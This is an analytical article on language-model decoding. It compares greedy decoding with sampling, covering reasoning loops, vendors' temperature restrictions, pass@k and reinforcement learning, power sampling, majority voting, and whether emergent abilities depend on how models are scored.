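To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model with about 85 million parameters on walks through a maze where a junction leads to five corridors, only one of which ends at the goal. The walker sometimes went back to the start, which was easy to learn, while the right corridor was hard to learn. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, although guessing a corridor would succeed in 20%. Sampling raised the model's success rate to only about 20%. When the training walks also included some wrong corridors, the model reached the goal in about 72% of mazes with sampling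 at temperature 1 and in almost none with greedy decoding. Even then, the sampled walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose corridors at random and returned to the start after each dead end. A perfect learner would give every corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few hundredths, and it ranked the same corridor first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Because greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked option, the model visited its top-ranked corridor 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of mazes. Sampling cut the visits to about 2.1 and raised success to about 99%, with walks no longer than the teacher's.

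Repetition then reinforces itself in reasoning models, as it did in GPT-2. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first maze by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. The model behaved normally at first, but once it had gone round the loop several times, the probability of going round again rose towards 1.

The maze experiments are much simpler than real reasoning, but OpenThinker3's logs contain similar behaviour. On one competition problem about pairing letters into words, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept restating how a word is formed and never finished. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the loop, that model continued with greedy decoding and made substantial progress.

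Better training can stop greedy decoding from looping, at least in a maze. When the training walks in the second version slightly favoured corridors not yet visited, greedy decoding reached the goal every time and never repeated a corridor. But Pipis and colleagues suspect that even a very large model will loop on some sufficiently hard problem. Their models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates they measured can't be applied to current systems.

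### What model makers recommend and allow

Makers of reasoning models have generally advised against greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which advise keeping the temperature high enough to avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly warns about temperatures below 1.0. It says that the company optimised the models' reasoning for 1.0, that problems at lower settings are most likely in complex mathematics and reasoning, and that earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature.

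*3DCodeBench* (2026) partly tests this warning. It had three Gemini 3 models reason at length and write code for three-dimensional objects, at five temperatures with three seeds each. Flash and Pro had indistinguishable results at temperatures 0 (greedy decoding), 0.7 and 1.0. Flash Lite, the smallest model, did best at 0.7. All three did worst at 2.0. The main harm from greedy decoding in this test was the added cost of longer reasoning, which increased sharply in the two Flash models and reached about 63,000 tokens per task in Flash Lite.

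Giving each method one attempt produces the same number of answers but doesn't use the same amount of computation. This hardly mattered in the tests by Song and colleagues, because greedy answers were usually about as long as sampled ones or slightly shorter. With a reasoning model, however, a single greedy attempt can use many more tokens than a sampled one, so a fair comparison should report tokens as well as accuracy.

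Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Claude Opus 5. Google's newest models ignore the setting, and Google plans to make future generations return an error. Both companies instead let users control how much the model reasons.

| Model | What happens if a request sets the temperature | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 | It works, but Google recommends 1.0 | Thinking level |
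| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The server ignores the setting | Thinking level |
| Claude Opus 5 | Any value except the default causes an error | Effort |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Some values cause an error | Effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting | Reasoning effort |

OpenAI lets users change the temperature on some models but not others. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message from GPT-5 nano, which rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1. Another developer, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that some later models accept temperature and top-p settings when reasoning is off. Outsiders can therefore test greedy decoding on those models only with reasoning off, which excludes the long reasoning that makes loops likely.

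Because of these restrictions, the objection to greedy tests no longer applies to outside evaluations of these models. Outsiders also can't measure $g_i$, so only the company can find out whether greedy decoding would do better. An outsider who counts repeated answers is measuring the model together with the company's decoding policy, and can't vary the policy to separate the two.

The objection to relying on one answer is stronger with sampling, because a single run's score depends partly on chance. Qwen2-7B's scores over 128 sampled runs on HumanEval had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the best and worst were 27.4 points apart. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.2 points. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the parameter for requesting several answers at once as unsupported, so evaluators have to send that model a separate request for each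 answer.

Advocates of determinism lose the temperature 0 setting, which was never fully reliable. Anthropic tells developers that it "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

### Choosing a policy for one answer

Greedy decoding or a low temperature is usually the better choice when a model answers directly and the result has to be exact, as in short programs, calculations and structured data. Each random draw can introduce a mistake, which a model that writes no working has little opportunity to correct. The Phi-4 results suggest that temperatures up to about 0.4 do little harm to accuracy, so developers who want some variation can still have it.

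For long reasoning, sampling at the temperature the model's maker recommends works better than greedy decoding. The model can correct many of its own mistakes, so an unlucky token does less harm, whereas greedy decoding can make it repeat an unhelpful step until it runs out of tokens. The case for sampling is strongest for small distilled models on hard problems. It is weaker for a model like QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4% of greedy answers. A developer who needs greedy output from such a model could detect loops and restart those answers with sampling.

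On multiple-choice questions, greedy decoding and sampling differ little in average accuracy, but greedy decoding needs no seed. Sampling does slightly better on easy open-ended requests, but it raised AlpacaEval scores by at most 2.4 points, and it lowered Mistral-7B's score by the same amount.

The best temperature varies between questions, even within one benchmark. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measured how the chance of success on each question changed with temperature. It found that harder questions were less likely to share an efficient setting, although this tendency grew only logarithmically with difficulty. Greedy decoding can therefore do better on average even when a sample would be more likely to succeed on many of the questions.

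## Whether many samples reveal hidden ability or only give more attempts

Greedy decoding usually does at least as well as sampling on short, exact tasks when each method gets one attempt. The claim that it hides ability therefore rests on experiments that draw several answers to each question. Joshi and colleagues report such experiments on classification, summaries and reasoning, mostly comparing one greedy answer with 8 to 16 samples. They take a vote among the samples for classification, use a program to pick the summary with the best scores, and count a reasoning question as solved if any sample is right.

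### Votes on short labels

For the rewritten GLUE items, Joshi and colleagues asked each model to answer in a fixed format, such as A, B or C, and drew the ten samples for each vote at temperature 0.7 with p = 0.9. GPT-4o kept 87–93% of its original accuracy on the rewritten items with voting, compared with 75–84% with greedy decoding. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gained 10 to 17 points from voting. Greedy decoding sometimes did better, as on the sentiment task, where Vicuna-7B kept 3 to 4 points more with it than with voting.

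A second experiment used BESSTIE, a set of Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English. After seeing four or eight solved examples, the models labelled a text as positive, negative or neutral, or decided whether it was sarcastic. Joshi and colleagues chose BESSTIE because it was released in late 2024, so the open models were unlikely to have trained on its labels. They report that a vote of 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 points for most models.

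Their charts for ten individual models show a lower range. The 20 gains run from 5 points, for LLaMA-3 70B on sentiment and Phi-2 on sarcasm, to 18 points, for LLaMA-2 13B on sarcasm. Six are below 8. Most are the highest gain among 140 combinations of temperature and sample count (20 temperatures and seven sample counts), and picking the best combination on the test questions favours voting. The colour scale also starts at zero, so a setting where voting did worse than greedy decoding would look the same as one where it had no effect.

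Gains of this size are puzzling if the models wrote only a label, because a vote on one-token answers converges on the greedy answer. A vote of 16 can still differ from it by chance. If two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, these become 0.64 and 0.36 at T = 0.7, and the vote picks the less likely label about 13% of the time if the evaluator breaks ties at random. That chance is the same whether the greedy answer is right or wrong, so the vote is as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

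Longer labels don't change this much. "Sarcastic" and "non_sarcastic" begin with different tokens, so the first token normally settles which label follows.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may prefer a wrong label because of how the model words it. This can happen when the correct label's probability is split between two forms, like "autumn" and "fall" in the earlier example. But a split doesn't always let sampling recover the correct label. Suppose the model gives "non_sarcastic" a probability of 0.45, "sarcastic" 0.30 and "Sarcastic" 0.25. At the experiment's temperature of 0.7, "non_sarcastic" rises to 0.502, so the vote is almost a tie. For the explanation to work, the correct label's probability must be split among more forms, or more evenly. An evaluator could get the same gain without sampling by adding up the probabilities of each label's forms.

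The models may have written reasoning before the label, in which case a vote could differ from greedy decoding. Or the extraction script may have failed on some greedy outputs, while the vote had 16 chances to include a readable label. That would be a formatting problem and wouldn't show a hidden ability to recognise sarcasm.

The charts also describe an effect that voting can hardly produce. For Mistral-7B on sentiment, Joshi and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points that falls rapidly towards zero above 32 samples. At a fixed temperature, extra votes only change the result where two labels are nearly tied. With two competing labels, going from 25 to 63 votes can lower the chance of a correct result on any one question by at most about 11 percentage points, so losing a 10-point gain would require nearly every question to be a near-tie with a wrong label slightly ahead. But when they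 discuss the placeholder chart, they say that accuracy keeps rising by 2 to 5 points between 16 and 64 samples.

### Summaries chosen by the scores that define success

The summarisation experiment used InstruSum, which pairs news articles with instructions, such as to write two sentences on the financial impact. Joshi and colleagues gave each summary separate scores between 0 and 1 for correct content, length, required names or keywords, phrases to avoid, and style. A summary succeeded if all five scores reached fixed thresholds.

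LLaMA-3 succeeded on 48% of instructions with greedy decoding and 64% with eight samples. Mixtral-8×22B improved from 49% to 68%, but Phi-2 improved only from 30% to 35%.

But the program multiplied each of the eight summaries' four scores for following instructions and kept the summary with the highest product, using the content score to break ties. The same scores then determined success. This is close to checking whether any of the eight passes, so some gain is almost guaranteed by the design.

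This is a slightly different question, because the summary with the highest product of scores can still fail. If every threshold is 0.7, a summary with four scores of 0.8 passes, and its product is 0.41. A summary with three scores of 1 and one of 0.5 fails, but the program picks it because its product is 0.50.

Choosing the sample with the highest noisy score also inflates that score. If a judge rates eight equally good summaries with random errors of standard deviation 0.1, the highest rating will be about 0.14 above the average. LLaMA-3's mean style score rose by 0.11 and its length score by 0.09, while its content score rose by only 0.02. A classifier or another language model assigned the style score, so its errors could account for some of that rise. Length and keywords are easier to measure reliably.

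A writing tool could legitimately generate eight summaries and keep one of the right length. But Joshi and colleagues derived the requirements partly from a human-written summary, and the content score compares each candidate with that summary, which a real user would not have. It would be more convincing to choose the summary using the instruction alone and have independent readers judge it.

### One right answer in sixteen

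Joshi and colleagues tested reasoning on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. They compared the accuracy of one greedy answer with the share of questions on which at least one of 16 samples was right.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that tossed a coin would almost always pass this test:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} \approx 0.99998$$

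A model that guessed at random between two options would be right half the time with a single answer and almost always right at least once in 16 attempts, so it would show an "exploration gain" of 50 points from guessing alone. With four options, at least one of the 16 guesses would still be right 99% of the time. The mathematics problems are harder to guess because the answer can be any number, but sampling still gets 16 attempts while greedy decoding gets one.

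An evaluator can also make many attempts without random sampling. They could word each question in 16 ways, take a greedy answer to each version and count the questions for which at least one answer is right. If this solved as many questions as drawing 16 samples, the gain would come from having more attempts and not from sampling.

The results table, which holds simulated values, also disagrees with itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, it gives greedy accuracy as 0.67 and any-of-16 accuracy as 0.82, a gain of 0.15. It gives the share of collapsed failures, where the greedy answer is wrong but some sample is right, as 31%. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a share of greedy mistakes. Greedy decoding makes mistakes on 33% of questions, so sampling can add at most

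$$0.33 \times 0.31 \approx 0.10$$

The figures in the table can't all come from a single set of answers, real or simulated. They are averages over three benchmarks, so the gain could be larger if the mistakes and the recoverable mistakes were concentrated on the same benchmark. But the gains in this model's chart range from about 5 to 22 points, which is too even a spread to make up the difference.

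These experiments do not show whether sampling reveals abilities that greedy decoding hides. Better evidence comes from research on how training changes the share of right answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards correct answers. If the base model could already occasionally produce those answers, training may only have made them more frequent.

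Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and related models on programming and problems that include pictures. They sampled all answers at T = 0.6 and p = 0.95.

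Pass@k is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, average accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

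The two curves can cross because pass@1 measures the average share of samples that are correct, while pass@k at large k depends mostly on whether each problem's share is above zero. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of samples. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average rises from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model solves both problems almost every time and the trained model solves only one.

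Guessing is a serious alternative explanation for some of the successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 times. With 1,024 guesses, the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind right answers to hard questions, as Brown and colleagues had done in earlier research on repeated sampling. Yue's team looked at questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, the base model produced valid working at least once for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had seven such questions. One was unclear, and the model produced valid working for five of the other six. The trained model produced valid working for four of six.

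These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the GSM8K results. The AIME sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that some rare successes come from real solutions. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a random program would almost never pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. It also gave high token probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. A text can still be very unlikely when each of its tokens has a high probability. For example, a 600-token answer with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸. The claim therefore makes sense only for kinds of solution, not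 particular texts.

Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation improved on the base model at every number of samples. The distilled model was a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities, so the lack of a similar gain after reinforcement learning is evidence that the training added none.

The loss of variety explains only part of the result. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better with many samples.

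All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the training was short. One programming model, for example, was trained for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model. The results show a common effect of this training in 2025, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

The two curves also provide little evidence about greedy decoding, because both come from sampling. The base model's low score at k = 1 is the average accuracy of a random sample. An evaluator who sampled once would underestimate what the base model could reach in 256 attempts, and one who used greedy decoding might too.

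### Getting the gain without an answer key

If training mainly makes likely solutions more frequent, a better decoding policy might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sharpening the distribution over whole answers. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescale:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

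Lowering the temperature applies the same formula to each token separately, which can have the opposite effect from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. B has only one continuation, so its complete answer has a probability of 0.4. Sharpening whole answers with α = 2 gives A a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so B becomes more likely than A. Sampling each token at T = 0.5 makes A even more likely than before, as in the earlier example. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable answer over an opening that leads to several less probable ones.

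Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeatedly revising a draft. Their program picks a random position in the draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities. It works in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites per block, with α = 4. No step uses the right answer, and the user gets one final text.

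| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programs (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programs | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

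Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. The programming comparison gives power sampling an advantage, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

The improvement from power sampling is better evidence of hidden ability than a high pass@k, because nobody has to pick out the right answer afterwards. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points between the base model and power sampling. Lowering the temperature moves the output towards greedy decoding, so in this case random sampling without a lowered temperature hid what the model could do.

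The remaining 5.8 points show something that ordinary decoding misses, but power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as a normal answer to get them. With that many tokens, one could instead draw eight or nine ordinary samples and take a vote.

Several papers in 2026 made the method more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cut its latency more than tenfold and argues that the reasoning abilities credited to reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several drafts at once and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 tests and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain, so its method uses the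 extra computation there.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute the explanation for these gains in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that the programs don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In a test of *Power-SMC* with 64 drafts, the effective number of drafts fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final drafts had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α also had little effect on how probable the answers were.

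A simpler method reproduced most of the gains. It samples several drafts at low temperature and regularly keeps and copies the most probable ones. Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. This improved on low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task fairly well, and the gains were noisy. They conclude that the benefit comes from finding texts that already have high probability under the model.

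On that account, greedy decoding falls short because it is bad at finding probable answers, not because it lacks randomness. Talwar and colleagues cite earlier research that consistently improved on greedy decoding by using the model's own probability for an answer as a reward. A deterministic program could search in the same way.

### Better samples can lose the vote

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that sharpening often makes voting less accurate, even though it makes right answers more frequent. They tested three models on three benchmarks and compared a vote over eight ordinary samples with a vote after sharpening at α = 4. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points.

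A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two texts lead to the right answer, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.13. One text with a probability of 0.24 leads to a wrong answer, and 41 others with 0.01 each lead to 41 different wrong answers. The right answer leads by 0.35 to 0.24. With α = 4, the 41 unlikely texts practically disappear:

| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
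| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Strongest wrong answer | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Vote over very many samples | right | wrong |

A single sample is now more likely to be right, and eight samples are more likely to include a right answer, but the vote selects a wrong one. The answer in the single most probable text has overtaken the answer that had the most support. Higher accuracy per sample or higher pass@k therefore doesn't imply a more accurate vote.

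The same power also affects some questions far more than others. At α = 4, sharpening multiplies a text's advantage over another by e³, or about 20, if it was e times as likely, and by e¹⁵, or more than 3 million, if it was e⁵ times as likely. Yang, Sun and Ma correct for this by weighting each vote by the text's rank among the samples for the same question, giving the top ranks little extra weight. This weighting reversed the losses and did better than an ordinary vote.

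### When a rare right answer counts as an ability

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of 1,000 samples. Yue and colleagues would count the question as within the model's potential if they drew enough samples to find that answer. In ordinary speech, ability means more than this, just as opening a three-digit lock by trying every combination doesn't show that someone knows the code.

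The lock and the AIME question have the same chance of a lucky guess, so a model with no mathematical ability would average one success in 1,000 attempts on AIME. One working program in 1,000 attempts is evidence of some ability, because guessing would almost never produce one. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens entirely at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A high pass@k is evidence of ability only to the extent that it exceeds what guessing would give, or if the working behind the answer is sound.

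Rare successes deserve attention partly because training can make them common. The run that raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% appears to have helped mostly on problems the base model could already solve. Talwar and colleagues also cite a study in which training on a single example recovered most of the usual gain, and another in which rewards barely related to correctness still improved mathematical reasoning. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so these results suggest that much of the skill was already there. "Latent ability" is a reasonable name for a skill that a little training or a better decoding policy can bring out. Whether a particular rare answer reflects such a skill still has to be tested, since training also eliminated the model's occasional successes on some problems.

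The usefulness of a rare success depends on what the user can do with the samples. The table covers the case where the other wrong answers are scattered, so none of them comes close to winning the vote.

| Share of samples that are right | Share with the commonest wrong answer | One sample is right | At least one of 16 is right | Vote over very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | over 99.9% | right |
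| 10% | 30% | 10% | 81% | wrong |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.1% | 1.6% | wrong |

With a reliable checker, even the last row can be useful. A programmer with a good set of tests would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one working program, which may be worth running for a valuable problem. If one of the programs works, the model and the tests have together solved a problem that the model alone would almost always have failed.

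The checker has to be very strict when right answers are this rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 samples, it accepts about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only one in 11 accepted answers is right. Drawing more samples doesn't improve that proportion. A benchmark avoids the problem by checking against an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

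A vote needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. Joshi and colleagues note that self-consistency, which takes a vote over answers with written reasoning, greatly improved scores on GSM8K. This is the best support for their claim that sampling can show abilities that one greedy answer misses. The evidence applies to questions in the first row of the table, where the right answer is already the most common, but not to questions where it appears once in 1,000 samples.

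Someone who asks for medical advice and reads one reply can't check several samples for a correct one or take a majority vote among them. If the model gives the right advice once in 1,000 samples, that person will almost certainly get one of the other 999 replies. The relevant measure is how often a single reply is right under the decoding policy the service uses. Testing the model with 16 or 256 samples can raise its score but doesn't change the reply that person gets.

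## Whether emergent abilities disappear under greedy decoding

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models don't have and larger models do, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). For prompts that include a few solved examples, they looked for scores that stay at chance up to a certain model size and then rise well above it. Reported cases include multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

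Joshi and colleagues claim in their abstract that sampling reveals "phase-like transitions" in the chance of success as models grow, and that these transitions effectively vanish when an evaluator looks only at greedy answers. This is a stronger claim than that greedy decoding lowers scores, because scores could be 10 points lower at every model size and still jump at the same size.

There is reason to doubt that emergent abilities disappear under greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues describe taking one greedy answer per question as the classical way to test models with a few solved examples, and they cite Wei and colleagues among those who used it. If they are right, researchers first saw these sharp rises in greedy scores.

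### Gains from sampling at different model sizes

To support the claim, Joshi and colleagues would need to plot success against model size under both policies and find a jump in only one of the curves. They publish no such plot. A heatmap shows each model's accuracy on sentiment and sarcasm under both policies, but doesn't plot it against size. For the summarisation experiment, they say they tested the LLaMA and Gemma families at several sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the results table has only one row for each family.

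The gains from voting allow a partial check. If a gain grows with model size, the voting score is rising faster than the greedy score. If it shrinks, the greedy score is rising faster. Joshi and colleagues chart the gains on sentiment and sarcasm one model at a time, and three families have charts for two sizes each:

| Smaller and larger model | Task | Gain, smaller model (points) | Gain, larger model (points) | Score that rises faster |
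|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B and 70B | Sentiment | 6 | 5 | Greedy |
| LLaMA-3 8B and 70B | Sarcasm | 13 | 10 | Greedy |
| Gemma-2 9B and 27B | Sentiment | 14 | 17 | Voting |
| Gemma-2 9B and 27B | Sarcasm | 17 | 10 | Greedy |
| Mixtral 8×7B and 8×22B | Sentiment | 7 | 8 | Voting |
| Mixtral 8×7B and 8×22B | Sarcasm | 7 | 8 | Voting |

If accuracy under voting jumped from 30% to 80% while greedy accuracy stayed at 30%, the gain from voting would grow by 50 points, but the largest growth in the table is 3 points. With two sizes per family, we couldn't tell a jump from a steady rise anyway. Joshi and colleagues write that voting adds less as models in a family get bigger, whereas a transition hidden by greedy decoding would make it add more.

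Their other experiments suggest the opposite. In the summarisation table, the success rate rises from 30% for Phi-2 to 49% for Mixtral-8×22B with greedy decoding, and from 35% to 68% with the best of eight samples. The rise is smaller with greedy decoding but still present, and the method used to pick the best sample favoured sampling. In the reasoning table, which contains simulated values, the gain is 15 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 11 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 8 for Mixtral-8×7B. Their greedy accuracies are 67%, 62% and 64% respectively, so the weakest model has the second-largest gain. This doesn't fit Joshi and colleagues' claim that stronger models gain more.

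Sampling could still reveal a transition that greedy decoding misses. In the earlier arithmetic example, suppose "The" remains the most likely opening at every model size, while the share of correct samples rises from 40% to 60%. Greedy decoding fails at every size, but the accuracy of a vote over 63 samples rises from about 5% to 95%. The model changes gradually, and voting causes most of the apparent jump.

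### All-or-nothing scores

A scoring rule can also produce a jump. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p, independently of the others. If an evaluator gives credit only when every step is right, the chance of success is $p^{20}$:

| Chance that one step is right | Average number of right steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.01 |
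| 0.90 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 0.67 |

An evaluator who counts correct steps sees steady improvement, while one who checks only the final result sees models go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The calculation doesn't depend on greedy decoding, because p can also be the chance that a randomly sampled step is correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, accuracy and exact match give no partial credit, so they show sharp jumps where the probability of the right token improves smoothly. The argument doesn't cover every case. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note that Schaeffer and colleagues still classed as emergent 8% of the datasets with strong breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

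### How greedy decoding can sharpen a rise

Greedy decoding adds its own threshold. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 in four models of increasing size. A single sampled answer is right with that probability, so its expected score rises gradually. The greedy score is 0, 0, 1 and 1, because it changes only when the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

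On a whole test, the result depends on whether the questions cross this threshold together. Let s stand for a model's skill and d for a question's difficulty, and suppose the right answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-(s-d)})$. Greedy decoding is right whenever s is greater than d. If G(s) is the average greedy score at skill s, the average score of a single sample is

$$\int G(s-u)\,\lambda(u)\,du, \qquad \lambda(u) = \frac{e^{-u}}{(1+e^{-u})^2}$$

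The weights λ(u) add up to 1, so the sampled score is an average of the greedy scores at nearby levels of skill. Averaging can flatten a rise but can't make its steepest part steeper, so in this simple case greedy decoding can't hide a jump that appears in single samples.

| Questions | Policy | Score at s = −1 | Score at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (d = 0) | Greedy | 0 | 1 |
| All equally hard (d = 0) | One sample | 0.27 | 0.73 |
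| Difficulty varies widely (standard deviation 3) | Greedy | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Difficulty varies widely (standard deviation 3) | One sample | 0.39 | 0.61 |

When the questions vary widely in difficulty, they cross the threshold at different sizes, and the two policies give nearly the same curve.

Measurements on ordinary text fit the second case. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often a model's top-ranked token, the one greedy decoding would pick, is the token that actually comes next. They tested 24 models from four families on four datasets. If R is the share of tokens ranked first and S is the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary), they found that

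$$-\log R \propto S^{-\alpha}$$

with a close fit and an exponent α below 0.1. Greedy accuracy on single tokens therefore improves smoothly across models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude.

To explain emergence, Yue, Zhou and colleagues then require N correct tokens in a row, which has probability $R^N = \exp(-C N S^{-\alpha})$ for some constant C if the tokens are independent. They conclude that a larger N makes the transition sharper, but N only multiplies C in the formula, so increasing it moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale of size. With α = 0.1, the success rate rises by at most about 8 percentage points when the model becomes ten times larger, and raising p from 0.80 to 0.98 in the 20-step example would take a model about 27 billion times larger.

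All-or-nothing scoring can turn a modest improvement in each step of a task into a large improvement in the score, but general progress in predicting text is too slow to produce a sudden jump by itself. For scores on a real test to rise sharply, the model must improve at the individual steps of that task much faster than it improves at predicting text in general.

### Success rates too small to see

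A score of zero may hide steady progress. Suppose four successive models solve a type of problem in 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of samples. On a test of 100 questions with one sample each, they would get an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 questions right. The first two models will probably both score zero, so the ability will seem to appear in the third or fourth, even though the success rate rose tenfold with each model.

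In 2023, Hu and colleagues proposed PassUntil, a method for measuring such tiny success rates with very large numbers of samples. An evaluator can sample until a chosen number of answers, r, have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K, with a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{r}$ when successes are rare. For a rate of 0.01%, collecting 100 successes takes about a million samples and gives a relative error of about 10%. Measuring any rare success also requires a strict automatic check and a task whose answer is hard to guess.

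This is the best argument for sampling in the debate over emergence, because greedy answers can't reveal such a rate. But it works against the claim that sampling reveals transitions. In this example, the greedy score might jump from zero to a high value, while the sampled success rate rises gradually, starting several models earlier.

### Sudden changes during training

Some jumps remain when no decoding policy is involved. One source is the training seed, which fixes a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. This seed is separate from the one a sampler uses to draw tokens. Studies of model size usually train one model at each size, so they can't show how much the result depends on the training seed.

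Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some of the models handled the longer numbers well and the rest mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs was growing.

Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores are then 13.5%, 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. A researcher who trains one model per size is most likely to see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and may conclude that the ability appears at the third size.

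Zhao, Qin and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. This measure has no threshold and requires no generated text, but the two groups remained. Single-layer models never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared abruptly at a certain depth.

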